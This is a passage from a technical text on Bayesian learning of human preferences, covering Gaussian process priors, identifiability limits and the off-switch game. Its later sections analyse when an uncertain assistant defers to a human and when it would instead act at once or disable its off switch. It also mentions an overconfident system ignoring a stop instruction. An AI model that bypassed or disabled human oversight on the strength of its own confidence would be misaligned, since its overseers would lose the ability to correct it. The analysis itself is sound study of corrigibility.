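Benavoli and Azzimonti illustrate the method with Alice, a simulated householder who has three favourite temperatures, for exercise, work and rest. The model uses a length scale of 1.5 degrees and is first fitted to her choices between 19 pairs of temperatures. None of these pairs includes 18 degrees, and the fitted model leaves it uncertain whether she prefers 20 degrees to 18. After 40 pairs, it assigns a probability close to 1 that she does, though none of the pairs compares those two temperatures directly. A linear reward function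 could not describe Alice's preferences, because it cannot have three peaks.

### Which reward functions the prior can reach

If one situation $x_i$ is held fixed, the kernel becomes a function of the other situation. For the squared exponential kernel, this function is a bump centred on $x_i$. The kernel's reproducing kernel Hilbert space contains all weighted sums of such functions, with positive or negative weights, and the limits of those sums under a suitable measure of size. In *Reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces of Gaussian priors*, van der Vaart and van Zanten (2008) prove that the support of a zero-mean Gaussian process is the closure of this space, meaning all functions that its members can approximate as closely as one likes.

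The closure matters because the prior may give the collection itself probability zero. *Constructing Gaussian Processes via Samplets* (2024) notes that the posterior mean always lies in the collection, even though most draws from the prior do not. The system's best guess is therefore smoother than a typical function drawn from its prior. This guess is a sum of bumps centred on the observed situations, and far from all of them it returns to the prior mean.

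The range of functions the theorem allows depends on the kernel. A linear kernel generates only weighted sums of the features. Choi and Kim's base distribution, which draws each feature's weight from a bell curve, is a Gaussian process with a linear kernel. For the squared-exponential kernel, the closure contains every continuous function on a closed and bounded region, as the lecture slides *Computational Statistics Gaussian Processes* state. In *The Kernel Cookbook*, Duvenaud calls this kernel "universal" because of this property.

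A function can be in the prior's support and still be very unlikely. With a length scale of 10, the prior probability that the reward changes by 2 or more between two situations three units apart is below one in ten billion. With a length scale of 1, it is about 15%. Van der Vaart and van Zanten review results that link such differences in prior probability to the speed of learning. The posterior converges slowly to a function that the kernel's functions can approximate only with very large coefficients.

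Sudden changes in preference are a common difficulty for Gaussian process priors. A commuter who has to be at work by nine may not care about a five-minute delay at half past eight but care a lot about one at nine. Duvenaud warns that a single jump or kink can shorten the fitted length scale for the whole function, so the system stops generalizing even where tastes change gradually. One sign of this is that the length scale keeps shrinking as data accumulate. *DT-PBO* (2025) replaces the Gaussian process with a decision tree, which assigns the same reward to all situations in a region and lets the reward jump at the boundary. Across eight test functions, the tree found the preferred option about as efficiently as Gaussian processes did, and it did particularly well on rugged functions. This is consistent with Duvenaud's warning, although the tests used benchmark functions rather than people.

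### Features missing from the inputs

The word "universal" applies only to functions of the inputs. *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* (Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues, 2020) defines the reward of a course of action $\xi$ as $R(\xi) = f(\Psi(\xi))$, where $\Psi(\xi)$ is a short list of features and $f$ is a Gaussian process. For a car, the features might be its average speed and its smallest distance to another vehicle. Two drives that match on both features have a correlation of one under the kernel, so every function the prior can produce gives them the same reward. Even if one involves violent braking and the passenger rejects it every time, the model still predicts 50:50 for the next choice between them.

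A flexible kernel can capture interactions between inputs, but it can't make up for a missing input. Take the earlier user who wants short answers to factual questions and long ones to everything else. A weighted sum of answer length and question type can't represent this user, because it favours either short answers or long ones for both types. A squared-exponential kernel on the same two inputs can. If length is the only input, no kernel can represent the user, because the model can't distinguish the two types of question.

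Van der Vaart and van Zanten show how to widen a Gaussian prior that misses some directions by adding independent Gaussian components that cover them. But a missing feature can't be added until someone notices the omission and measures the feature. Long lists of features also have drawbacks. Bıyık and colleagues keep theirs short to limit computation, and each extra feature is another way in which situations can be far apart.

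### Fitting the settings or averaging over them

Everything so far takes the kernel's settings as known. *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization* (2018) lists three ways to learn them. The system can pick the settings that make the data most probable, or add a prior over settings and pick the most probable ones, or keep the whole posterior and average its predictions:

$$P(R \mid D) = \int P(R \mid D, \psi)\, P(\psi \mid D)\, d\psi.$$

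The settings $\psi$ correspond to the population distribution in the hierarchy, and the predictions reflect uncertainty about $\psi$ only if they are averaged over its possible values. Chu and Ghahramani acknowledge that a full Bayesian treatment requires this averaging, but they choose a single best value because averaging might require too much computation.

A small example shows the price. Let the length scale be either 1 or 10, with equal probability, and keep the other settings as before. A first rating of 1 leaves those odds unchanged, since a single rating is equally probable under both. The person then rates a second situation, three units away. If that rating is also 1, the odds favour the long length scale by 3 to 1. If it is −1, they favour the short one by about 200 to 1. The variance at a third situation, another three units further on, is then:

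| | Second rating is 1 | Second rating is −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Length scale fixed at 10 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Single best length scale | 0.17 | 1.00 |
| Average over both | 0.51 | 1.00 |

Fitting the length scale lets the system respond to a surprise, which it can't do when the length scale is fixed. But when the ratings agree, a system that fits the length scale treats odds of 3 to 1 as certainty and reports a third of the variance it should.

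*Gaussian Process Uniform Error Bounds with Unknown Hyperparameters for Safety-Critical Applications* (2021) explains that with little data, short and long length scales can both explain the observations, so the fitted value may be too long. *Bayesian Active Learning with Fully Bayesian Gaussian Processes* (2022) adds that the posterior over settings is then likely to have two separate peaks, and that errors in the fitted value compound when the system uses its own variance to decide what to ask next. *Approximate Inference for Fully Bayesian Gaussian Process Regression* (2019) finds that single best values vary a lot and understate the uncertainty of predictions.

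More data does not reliably fix the problem. Hadji and Szabó (2019), in *Can we trust Bayesian uncertainty quantification from Gaussian process priors*, proved that fitting the scale of a slightly modified squared-exponential kernel gives overconfident error bars for a large class of true functions. Under some extra restrictions, widening the bars by a logarithmic factor corrects this. Their proof covers an idealized model of continuous measurements, but they saw the same pattern in simulations of small classification problems, which resemble choices between two options.

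Averaging has drawbacks too. The integral has no exact solution, so the system has to approximate it, usually by sampling many settings and mixing their predictions. *Sparse Gaussian Process Hyperparameters* (2022) says that averaging may be counterproductive in simple cases, and that it mainly benefits kernels with many settings, where overfitting is worse and harder to detect. A kernel for preferences can easily have many settings. Chu and Ghahramani, for example, allow a separate length scale for each feature, so that the system can learn to ignore a feature by making its length scale very long. A system that fits a single value for each length scale can therefore all but remove a feature based on a few choices. Levine, Koltun and Popović, in *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes*, put a prior on such settings, but they use it to rule out degenerate solutions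 rather than to average over the settings.

### Principals who share a mean and a kernel

What the system learns from several users depends on which unknown settings they share. If they share only the kernel, the system learns from earlier users how quickly tastes change and which features matter, but not what people like, so a new user's expected reward is still zero everywhere.

To learn what people like, the system also needs an unknown mean function that they have in common. Write principal $i$'s reward function as

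$$R_i(x) = m(x) + d_i(x),$$

where $m$ and the individual deviations $d_i$ are independent Gaussian processes. Suppose ten earlier users have each given the same situation a rating of 1, with noise variance 0.1. If the shared part has variance 0.8 and the individual part 0.2, the eleventh user's reward there has mean 0.96 and variance 0.23. More users would push the variance down towards 0.20 and no further, because the rest belongs to the individual. With the two variances swapped, the same ten ratings give a mean of 0.69 and a variance of 0.86.

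The system can also learn the split. Ten identical ratings favour the first version over the second by about 250 to 1, whereas widely scattered ratings would favour the second.

### Smooth variation or separate types

Under this model, people's rewards for any given situation form a bell curve around a common value, and two people almost surely have different reward functions. A Dirichlet process would probably put the three commuters from the earlier example in one type at first, but here their estimates differ as soon as their choices do. The system pulls each commuter's estimate towards the group's average, less strongly as that commuter makes more choices.

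When the population is divided, a mixture model does better than a Gaussian process. Suppose half the users give long answers a reward of +1 and half give them −1, and a new user's noisy rating is 0.3, again with noise variance 0.1. Under a mixture that has learned the two types, the odds that this user's true reward is +1 are about 400 to 1. A Gaussian process with mean 0 and variance 1 gives an estimate of 0.27, with a standard deviation of 0.30, which describes a nearly indifferent user, though this population has none. If tastes do vary smoothly, 0.27 is a sensible estimate and the mixture's strong preference for +1 is a mistake.

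A designer who suspects both patterns can use a Gaussian process as the base distribution of a Dirichlet process. Each type then has its own smooth reward function, but all these functions are drawn using the same kernel and the same inputs. Adding more types therefore does not help the passenger who hates violent braking.

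## What choices cannot reveal under any prior

The model that got violent braking wrong lacked an input that a designer could add. Other limits remain even when a system has every relevant input and unlimited data. By Bayes' rule, if two hypotheses assign the same probability to everything the system could observe, their posterior odds always equal their prior odds. Adding a level of hierarchy helps only if the hypotheses make different predictions about something observable, whether in this principal's behaviour or in someone else's.

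### Reward functions that fit equally well

*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) characterized all the reward functions for which a given way of behaving is optimal. A reward of zero everywhere always qualifies, because then no action is better than any other. Noisy choices can rule it out, since a noisily rational person with nothing to gain would choose at random, but they still reveal only differences in reward. The probability that a person picks one answer over another depends on the gap between the answers' rewards, so adding 10 to both rewards doesn't change that probability (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). This ambiguity is harmless because it doesn't affect which answer is better.

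Actions with lasting consequences create a more troublesome ambiguity. Take any function $\Phi$ that gives each situation a number, and define

$$R'(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\Phi(s')] - \Phi(s),$$

where $s$ is the present situation, $a$ the action, $s'$ the next situation and $\gamma$ the discount on later rewards. Over a whole course of action the added terms cancel on average, except for one that depends only on the starting point. So for noisily rational behaviour in a single environment, no amount of data can tell $R$ from $R'$, as *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that these are the only changes to the rewards that leave behaviour the same, apart from changes to situations that never arise.

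Suppose a user walks to the station each morning and takes the train to work. One reward function gives 0 for the walk and 10 for the train ride. Setting $\Phi$ to 4 at the station and 0 elsewhere, without discounting, produces a second that gives 4 for the walk and 6 for the ride. Both add up to 10 and predict the same behaviour. Then roadworks close the path, and anyone who sets out for the station ends up back home. The first reward function now gives no reason to set out, but the second still gives 4 for each walk, so an assistant that maximized the total would send the user out again and again.

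Watching the user during the roadworks would resolve the ambiguity. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) note in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that an observer can remove this kind of ambiguity by watching optimal behaviour in enough different environments.

Watching more people in the same environment does not help. Applying the same $\Phi$ to every user's reward function leaves everybody's behaviour unchanged, so the system cannot distinguish the true population distribution from the altered copy. The extra level of a hierarchical prior only moves the choice between them from the prior to the hyperprior. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) reports a similar result, that degenerate reward functions such as a constant still fit the behaviour of several imperfect demonstrators. A hierarchical prior does help if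 some users encountered the roadworks, because the system can apply what it learned from them to users it has seen only on ordinary days.

### Preferences and irrationality

So far we have assumed that the observer knows the choice model. Armstrong and Mindermann asked what an observer can infer without knowing it. They describe a person by a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$, a rule that turns any reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all of the person's skill, biases and mistakes. The observer knows the person's behaviour $\pi$ perfectly and looks for pairs $(p, R)$ that satisfy $p(R) = \pi$.

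Every possible reward function belongs to such a pair. The proof takes one line: choose a planner that produces $\pi$ whatever the reward function is. Suppose a user always picks the longer of two answers. At least three pairs explain this:

| Planner | Reward function | What the assistant should do |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the best option | Long answers are better | Give long answers |
| Picks the worst option | Short answers are better | Give short answers |
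| Picks the long answer regardless | Zero for everything | Anything |

Armstrong and Mindermann argued that preferring simple explanations does not solve this problem, although it solves many similar ones. They measured the simplicity of a pair, consisting of a planner and a reward function, by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it. A program that outputs the simplest pair fitting the behaviour $\pi$ needs only a few more instructions to apply the planner to the reward function, which gives $\pi$. A few more turn $\pi$ into a degenerate pair, such as a planner that always produces $\pi$ together with a reward of zero. The degenerate pair is therefore almost as simple as the simplest pair that fits.

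A pair that people would find reasonable is probably more complex. It has to specify, for example, how much of what someone pays for a bottle of wine is due to anchoring, the tendency of an irrelevant number seen beforehand to shift the price people will accept. That figure cannot be determined from the behaviour alone. This part of the argument is a conjecture, supported by evidence that people from different cultures explain the same behaviour differently. Program length also depends on the programming language. A language could be designed to make the reasonable pair very short, but that would build the answer into the language.

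The problem of the reversed sign doesn't depend on the conjecture. If a planner $p$ and a reward function $R$ fit a person's behaviour, so do $-R$ and a planner that treats every reward as its opposite. The two negations take only a few extra instructions, so a simplicity prior can't separate the person's preferences from their exact opposite.

Ordinary systems avoid this result by assuming a choice model. Noisy rationality with a positive $\beta$, for example, excludes people who prefer the options they reject. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative, because they concern what counts as a mistake and no observation can establish them. They consider noisy rationality too strong an assumption, since people err systematically, and hope that weaker ones will be enough. They suspect that humans share some such assumptions, because people often agree about each other's preferences.

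A hierarchical prior over planners and reward functions does not remove the need for assumptions about them. If every person's reward function is negated and every planner responds to reward in the opposite way, all behaviour stays the same, so observing a million users gives no more evidence about the sign than observing one. But the hierarchy can extend an assumption about some people to others. For example, suppose a designer pays some people to win a game and assumes that they want the money. The system can infer how they plan from their mistakes and apply this to other users, provided that people plan the same way outside the game.

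### Principals who are still learning

People also make mistakes because they do not yet know what they like. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi et al., 2026) gives the example of a film viewer who tries several genres before settling on thrillers. The viewer learns how rewarding each choice was, but the system observes only the choices.

They first assumed only that the average reward the viewer misses per choice, compared with always choosing the best genre, goes to zero. A system can then find the best genre by predicting that the viewer's latest choice is the best one. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, a system acting on these predictions would miss at most 1 more in total reward than the viewer does. But in general it can't learn anything else. For example, always picking thrillers is optimal if thrillers are worth 1 and everything else 0, but also if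 all genres are worth the same. Any estimate must be far from at least one of these reward functions, and more data of the same kind will not reduce the error.

A viewer who keeps making mistakes reveals more. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also studied learners who choose by the softmax formula, with a known $\beta$ and estimates of their own rewards that converge to the true values. The system can then infer the differences in reward between genres from how often the viewer picks each one. If the long-run shares are 60% thrillers, 30% comedies and 10% documentaries, and $\beta = 1$, then the reward for thrillers is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ higher than for comedies, and the reward for comedies is $\ln 3 \approx 1.10$ higher than for documentaries. The average error of these estimates goes to zero, though slowly for genres that the viewer rarely picks.

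This is a strong assumption about how people learn. The paper notes that softmax choice models persistent error rather than exploration. A viewer who samples documentaries out of curiosity and then drops them would look, for a while, like someone who quite likes them. The system could learn from other viewers' histories how long such exploration usually lasts. Those histories could also help it rank comedies and documentaries for a committed thriller fan, but only if some similar viewers had to choose between the two when no thriller was available.

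### When the truth lies outside the support

Berk proved in 1966 that when every available hypothesis is wrong, the posterior concentrates on those whose predictions come closest to the data. The reason is visible in the odds between two reward functions. Let $q(c)$ be the true frequency of each choice $c$. After $n$ independent choices,

$$\frac{1}{n}\ln\frac{P(R_1 \mid D)}{P(R_2 \mid D)} \;\to\; \sum_c q(c)\,\ln\frac{P(c \mid R_1)}{P(c \mid R_2)}.$$

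The prior adds a fixed amount to the log odds, and that amount divided by $n$ goes to zero as $n$ grows. If the right-hand side is positive, the odds in favour of $R_1$ grow exponentially, even though $R_1$ is false. The measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average loss in log-probability from predicting with the wrong distribution.

Suppose again that a user wants short answers to factual questions and long ones to everything else, but the assistant's prior allows only "prefers short" and "prefers long". If 60% of the questions are factual and the user picks the preferred length 80% of the time, the user will pick the short answer about 56 times in 100. Each short choice multiplies the odds of "prefers short" by 4 and each long choice divides them by 4, so after 100 choices the odds favour "prefers short" by $4^{12}$, or about 17 million to 1. An assistant that acts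 on this belief gives the wrong length for the 40% of questions that are not factual.

If only 40% of the questions had been factual, the assistant would have been just as sure of the opposite. With an even split, it would never settle on either length. After 100 questions, one length could easily be ahead by ten choices by chance, and the assistant would then favor that length at odds of a million to one. Such confidence can also make a system ignore an instruction to stop, as in Carey's example of a system with a wrong reward model.

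Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, found that the mix of questions also affects the result when developers fit one reward function to users who disagree, as is common in language model training. In their example, half the users give answers A, B and C rewards of 6, 1 and 4, and the other half give them 3, 9 and 4. B has the highest average reward. With unlimited data, the fitted model ranks B highest if C makes up 2% of the answers in the comparisons, but ranks A highest if C makes up 4%, even though every user's preferences are the same in both cases.

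The posterior shows no sign of any of this, just as it showed none when the finite mixture forced the newcomer into a type. A separate check of predictions against observed choices can reveal the problem. The assistant above is nearly certain of a hypothesis that predicts 80 short choices out of 100, but it has seen only 56. Some robots use checks of this kind to detect missing features.

Adding a level to the hierarchy helps only if it widens the prior's support, such as by admitting reward functions that depend on the type of question. A hierarchy over the same two hypotheses makes the problem worse. After a thousand users with these mixed tastes, the system would infer that almost everyone prefers short answers, and it would start out nearly certain that the next user does too.

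### How strongly each hypothesis counts

Even if the prior's support contains the truth, a system that is still unsure has to weigh its hypotheses against one another. *Loudness* (Fallenstein and Stiennon, 2014) shows that probabilities alone do not determine how to do this. Suppose the system assigns probability 0.6 to the hypothesis that the principal prefers option A and 0.4 to the hypothesis that they prefer option B. If each hypothesis assigns a utility of 1 to the preferred option and 0 to the other, A has an expected utility of 0.6 and B has 0.4. But doubling a utility function does not change the preferences it represents. Doubling the one that favours B raises B's expected utility to 0.8, so the system switches to B even though it has learned nothing new.

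To see what is going on, let $P(m)$ be the probability of hypothesis $m$ and $u_m$ its utility function. Write $u_m = s_m v_m + c_m$, where $v_m$ runs from 0 for the worst outcome to 1 for the best, $s_m$ is the range and $c_m$ is the lowest value. The expected utility of an option $x$ is

$$\sum_m P(m)\,u_m(x) = \sum_m P(m)\,s_m\,v_m(x) + \sum_m P(m)\,c_m.$$

The last sum is the same for every option, so it cannot affect the decision. Dividing the rest by $\sum_k P(k)\,s_k$ does not affect the decision either, and leaves each $v_m$ with the weight

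$$L(m) = \frac{P(m)\,s_m}{\sum_k P(k)\,s_k}.$$

Fallenstein and Stiennon call $L(m)$ the loudness of the hypothesis. Doubling the scale of the utility function that favours B changes the weights from 0.60 and 0.40 to 0.43 and 0.57. Probability and scale affect decisions only through their product, so choosing the prior carefully is not enough if the scale is chosen carelessly. The scale also affects whether the system asks before acting. Learning the truth would raise expected utility from 0.6 to 1 before the doubling, and from 0.8 to 1.4 after it. If asking reduces utility by 0.5, the system asks only in the second case.

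If every utility function is rescaled to run from 0 to 1, adding an option that nobody would choose can change which option the system prefers. Suppose the new option, C, is nine units below B under the hypothesis that favours A, and level with A under the hypothesis that favours B. After rescaling, the first hypothesis gives A a utility of 1 and B a utility of 0.9, so the system now prefers B, whose expected utility is 0.94 against 0.60 for A. Fallenstein and Stiennon found no canonical basis for saying that someone's preferences would be twice as strong under one hypothesis as under another.

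This question seems not to arise in many systems that learn from choices, because their choice models assume a fixed noise level, which settles the answer. In the softmax formula, a person who picks one option over another 80% of the time has a reward gap of $1.39/\beta$, and a person who does so 95% of the time has a gap of $2.94/\beta$. If $\beta$ is the same for everybody, the model treats the more consistent person as caring about twice as much, though that person may only be more careful. Doubling the rewards and halving $\beta$ predicts the same choices, an equivalence that *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026) also notes in models of travel. Choices made without noise reveal even less. *Preference Identification* (2018) proves that enough choices between pairs of options reveal a person's ranking, but that estimates of utility converge only if the analyst selects those estimates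 in a particular way.

Even with a hyperprior over people's noise levels, the system can learn how the product of $\beta$ and reward varies across the population, but not how much of that variation comes from how carefully people choose and how much from how strongly they prefer some options to others. Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf's prior separates the two, but only by assuming that everyone's rewards add up to the same total, 1.

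### How many comparisons each person must make

A population's choices can be just as ambiguous as one person's. Suppose a thousand people each choose once between a short answer and a long one, and they split evenly. Perhaps nobody cares, or perhaps half firmly prefer short answers and half long ones. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) adds a third possibility, that people may have no answer to give and pick at random because the form requires a choice. The paper proves that one anonymous forced choice per person identifies only the overall split, however many people are asked.

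A second answer from each person separates indifference from lasting disagreement. Indifferent people agree with their own earlier answer half the time, and people with firm preferences always do. More generally, code the answers as $+1$ and $-1$, and let $\tau$ be the variance, across people, of each person's average answer. Saravanan and colleagues showed that $\tau$ equals the covariance between two answers from the same person, and that

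$$P(\text{two people disagree}) - P(\text{one person gives two different answers}) = \frac{\tau}{2}.$$

If half the population prefers each length and people pick their preferred length 80% of the time, two people disagree 50% of the time and one person asked twice changes their answer 32% of the time. The difference is 0.18, so $\tau = 0.36$. If people are indifferent, both rates are 50% and $\tau = 0$. Finding people who have no answer to give requires a form that lets them abstain.

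All this assumes that a person's two answers are independent given their preference. Someone who remembers the first answer and repeats it for consistency would appear to have a firm preference.

Two comparisons per person are not always enough to find out which option is better on average. Suppose 10% of people pick A over B with probability 0.95, and the rest with probability 0.45. With $\beta = 1$, the average reward gap is $0.1\ln(0.95/0.05) + 0.9\ln(0.45/0.55) \approx 0.11$ in favour of A. In the mirror-image population, with A and B swapped, it is 0.11 in favour of B. One comparison per person gives an even split in both populations, and two comparisons per person also give identical results. The results differ only with a third comparison, when 16.8% of people would pick A all three times in the first population and 15.0% in the second.

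Aiyer and Shao (2026) worked out the general rule in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* If a person picks A with probability $p$, the probability of any particular sequence of $d$ answers is a polynomial in $p$ of degree $d$. Two populations whose values of $p$ have the same first $d$ moments (the averages of $p$, $p^2$ and so on up to $p^d$) therefore cannot be told apart from $d$ comparisons per person. Their average reward gaps can still differ, because the gap, $\ln(p/(1-p))/\beta$, is not a polynomial in $p$. To rank options whose average rewards differ by at least $\Delta$, each person must repeat the same comparison on the order of $\log(1/\Delta)$ times, so halving $\Delta$ adds only a roughly fixed number of repeats. One of the paper's methods chooses the number of repeats at random and needs only a constant number per person on average.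 But $\beta$ must be known and the same for everyone, so these results depend on the same assumption about strength of preference.

Asking each person only once can lead a method to choose a much worse option than the best one available. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) considered utilities between 0 and 1 and proved that every method does badly on some population. At $\beta = 5$, the best option for that population has about 2.5 times the average utility of the option the method chooses. Real data come close to having one answer per person. Aiyer and Shao cite a chatbot comparison site that had collected 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, or fewer than three each on average, and those votes were not repeats of a single comparison.

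With one choice per person, a hierarchical prior can still estimate how tastes vary, but only by relying on its assumptions. The assistant that estimated the share of short-answer users from one noisy choice each had to assume that everyone had a definite preference and a known error rate. A hierarchy is more useful when it links a person's choices about different things, so that they can substitute for repeated choices about the same thing. *One for All* (2022) studies users who judge items by their distance from a personal ideal, using a measure of distance that all users share and the system has to learn. It derives how many items and how many comparisons per user are enough to identify both the ideals and the measure. If users measure distance in different ways, the truth is again outside the prior's support.

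## When uncertainty about preferences makes an assistant defer

A person's choices are consistent with many different preferences, so an assistant often has to act or defer while it is still unsure what its principal wants. Whether it gains by deferring depends on the probabilities it assigns to good and bad outcomes. Under a hierarchical prior, those probabilities are based largely on what it has learned about other people.

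### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, reduced the problem to one move by a robot and one reply by a human. The robot has a single possible action, worth $U$ to the human. The human knows $U$, while the robot has only a probability distribution over it. As in any assistance game, both receive the same payoff. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or press the off switch:

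| Robot's choice | Payoff if the human would allow the action | Payoff if the human would press the switch |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | $U$ | $U$ |
| Wait | $U$ | 0 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

Acting at once stands for anything that bypasses the human, such as disabling the switch. Let $\pi(U)$ be the probability that the human allows an action worth $U$. The incentive to defer, $\Delta$, is the expected payoff from waiting minus that of the better alternative:

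$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[\pi(U)\,U] - \max\{\mathbb{E}[U],\, 0\}.$$

A rational human allows the action if $U$ is at least zero and stops it otherwise. Write $G$ for the expected gain from the good cases, $\mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)]$, and $L$ for the expected loss from the bad ones, $\mathbb{E}[\max(-U,0)]$. Acting is worth $G - L$, and waiting is worth $G$, because the human blocks every bad case. If acting is better than switching off, waiting improves on it by $L$. If switching off is better, waiting improves on that by $G$. In both cases

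$$\Delta = \min\{G, L\}.$$

The paper's first theorem states that, with a rational human, $\Delta$ is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot assigns some probability to both $U > 0$ and $U < 0$.

Suppose an action is worth +1 with probability 0.9 and −5 with probability 0.1. Acting immediately has an expected value of $0.9 - 0.5 = 0.4$. Waiting has an expected value of 0.9, because the human would veto the action if it were worth −5, so the gain from waiting is $\Delta = 0.5$. If the robot's prior gives −5 zero probability, acting and waiting both have an expected value of 1, and $\Delta$ is zero. The robot then expects to gain nothing from the human's veto, even if the human would have used it.

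The theorem needs only a tiny probability of a bad outcome, but the incentive may then be tiny too. If the robot's belief is normal with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, then

$$\Delta = \sigma\,\varphi(\mu/\sigma) - |\mu|\,\Phi(-|\mu|/\sigma),$$

where $\varphi$ is the standard normal density and $\Phi$ its cumulative distribution function. With a mean of 1:

| Standard deviation | Chance that the action is bad | $\Delta$ |
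|---|---|---|
| 2 | 31% | 0.40 |
| 1 | 16% | 0.083 |
| 0.5 | 2.3% | 0.004 |
| 0.25 | 0.003% | 0.000002 |

A normal distribution always gives bad outcomes some probability, so the theorem applies to every row. In the last row, though, any inconvenience to the human would outweigh the benefit of waiting.

### Deferring as a way to learn

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their theorem to Good's 1967 theorem that free information never lowers the expected utility of a decision, provided the decision-maker updates by Bayes' rule and then picks the best option. In the off-switch game, the robot learns from the human's reply whether $U$ is positive or negative.

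The robot gains from waiting only if the human's reply depends on $U$. If the human presses the switch at random and allows the action with probability $p$, waiting is worth $p\,\mathbb{E}[U]$, which can't exceed the value of the better option between acting and switching off. A robot that models the human as a source of random interruptions therefore has no positive incentive to leave the switch working.

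*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) examines the assumptions with an example from Russell. An assistant called Rob is considering an expensive hotel for Alice and believes its value to her is uniformly distributed between −40 and 60. Booking at once is worth 10 on average, and asking her first is worth 18. If Rob is more confident that the hotel is worth booking, and the range is −10 to 90, booking is worth 40 and asking is worth 40.5.

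Neth points out that Rob might mishear Alice, taking a yes for a no or a no for a yes. If this happens with probability $e$, asking is worth $40.5 - 41e$ in the confident case, so booking at once is better when the error rate is above 1.2%. In the less confident case, asking is worth $18 - 26e$ and remains better until the error rate reaches 31%.

Neth's other objection is that an artificial agent might not value information. Good's theorem assumes an agent that maximizes expected utility and is certain that it will update correctly. Some decision theories that give extra weight to the worst case recommend avoiding information because it may be misleading. Exact Bayesian updating is also computationally intractable in general, and Neth argues that an agent with any doubt about its own updating can sometimes rationally refuse free information. The theorem's guarantee can therefore fail, but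 these arguments don't establish how often it would. In the less confident hotel case, a small chance of a faulty update would barely reduce an advantage of 8.

The guarantee also requires that asking carry no penalty. With a penalty of $c$, the robot waits only if $\Delta$ is greater than $c$, so a penalty of 1 would stop the confident Rob from asking but not the unsure one. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* lists this assumption and two others, a rational human and a game that lasts one round. In a longer game, a robot that lets the human switch it off also gives up whatever it could have learned or done later.

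### When the human makes mistakes

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car is certain that it should drive there safely, and the toddler could easily press an off switch for no good reason, so the car shouldn't offer one. In general, a robot that is certain of $U$ has no reason to wait for a human who might choose wrongly.

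Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, worked out the balance for any belief. Let $p$ be the probability that the action is good, $g$ its average value if it is good, and $\ell$ the average loss if it is bad. Suppose the human wrongly blocks a good action with probability $e_g$ and wrongly allows a bad one with probability $e_b$. Waiting is better than acting if and only if

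$$(1-p)\,(1-e_b)\,\ell \;>\; p\,e_g\,g.$$

The left side is the harm the human prevents, and the right side is the benefit lost through mistaken vetoes. In the earlier example, with error rates of 10%, the human prevents an expected harm of 0.45 and loses an expected benefit of 0.09. This leaves $\Delta = 0.36$, compared with 0.5 for a rational human. The condition is exact if the error rates depend only on whether the action is good or bad. If people err mostly when little is at stake, the loss from their mistakes is smaller than the loss calculated from the average values $g$ and $\ell$.

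The softmax choice model has this property. For a normal belief and a noisily rational human, Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, found a simple threshold. With $\beta$ as the human's reliability, as before, the robot gains by waiting exactly when

$$|\mu| < \frac{\beta\sigma^2}{2}.$$

The proof takes $\mu \ge 0$, since the negative case is its mirror image. Compared with acting, waiting changes the payoff by $-U$ whenever the human blocks the action, so

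$$\Delta = -\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{U}{1+e^{\beta U}}\right] = -\mathbb{E}\left[e^{-\beta U/2}\,\frac{U}{e^{\beta U/2}+e^{-\beta U/2}}\right].$$

Multiplying a normal density by $e^{-\beta U/2}$ shifts its mean down by $\beta\sigma^2/2$ and scales the density by a constant factor. The remaining fraction is an odd function of $U$, so its average is zero when the shifted mean is zero.

If the robot's belief has mean 1 and standard deviation 1, it should wait only if $\beta$ is above 2, meaning the human wrongly blocks an action worth 1 in less than 12% of cases. If the standard deviation is 0.25, $\beta$ has to be above 32, and the human can make that mistake at most about once in 80 trillion tries. So the tiny incentive in the last row of the table disappears if the human is even slightly unreliable.

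A designer could try to preserve deference by making the robot less certain than its evidence justifies. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues calculated the effect for a robot that receives a noisy estimate of what each customer wants. Inflating the robot's uncertainty raised $\Delta$, but the robot delivered the most value when its uncertainty matched the correct posterior. The loss in value from inflated uncertainty grew as the robot had more actions to choose from.

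### How earlier principals reduce deference to the next one

In that calculation, the designer knew how $U$ varied across customers, for instance from market research. An assistant with a hierarchical prior has to learn this distribution from the customers, and as it learns, its incentive to ask the next customer changes.

Take an invented case. An assistant has served $M$ principals, and all of them valued a certain action at +1. Its prior is a Dirichlet process, so by the seating rule the next principal is a fresh draw from the base distribution with probability $\alpha/(\alpha+M)$. Such a draw values the action at −5 half the time and at +1 otherwise. The probability that the next principal is harmed is therefore

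$$q = \frac{\alpha}{2(\alpha+M)}.$$

Suppose the principal gives the wrong answer 10% of the time. Asking prevents a loss of 5 in nine out of ten harmful cases, and wastes a gain of 1 in one out of ten good ones. Once the assistant has served more than $2\alpha$ principals, acting is better than doing nothing, and

$$\Delta = 4.5q - 0.1(1-q) = 4.6q - 0.1.$$

Deference pays only while $q$ is above $0.1/4.6 \approx 0.022$. Substituting the formula for $q$ gives $M < 22\alpha$, so it ends after 22 earlier principals if $\alpha = 1$ and after 110 if $\alpha = 5$:

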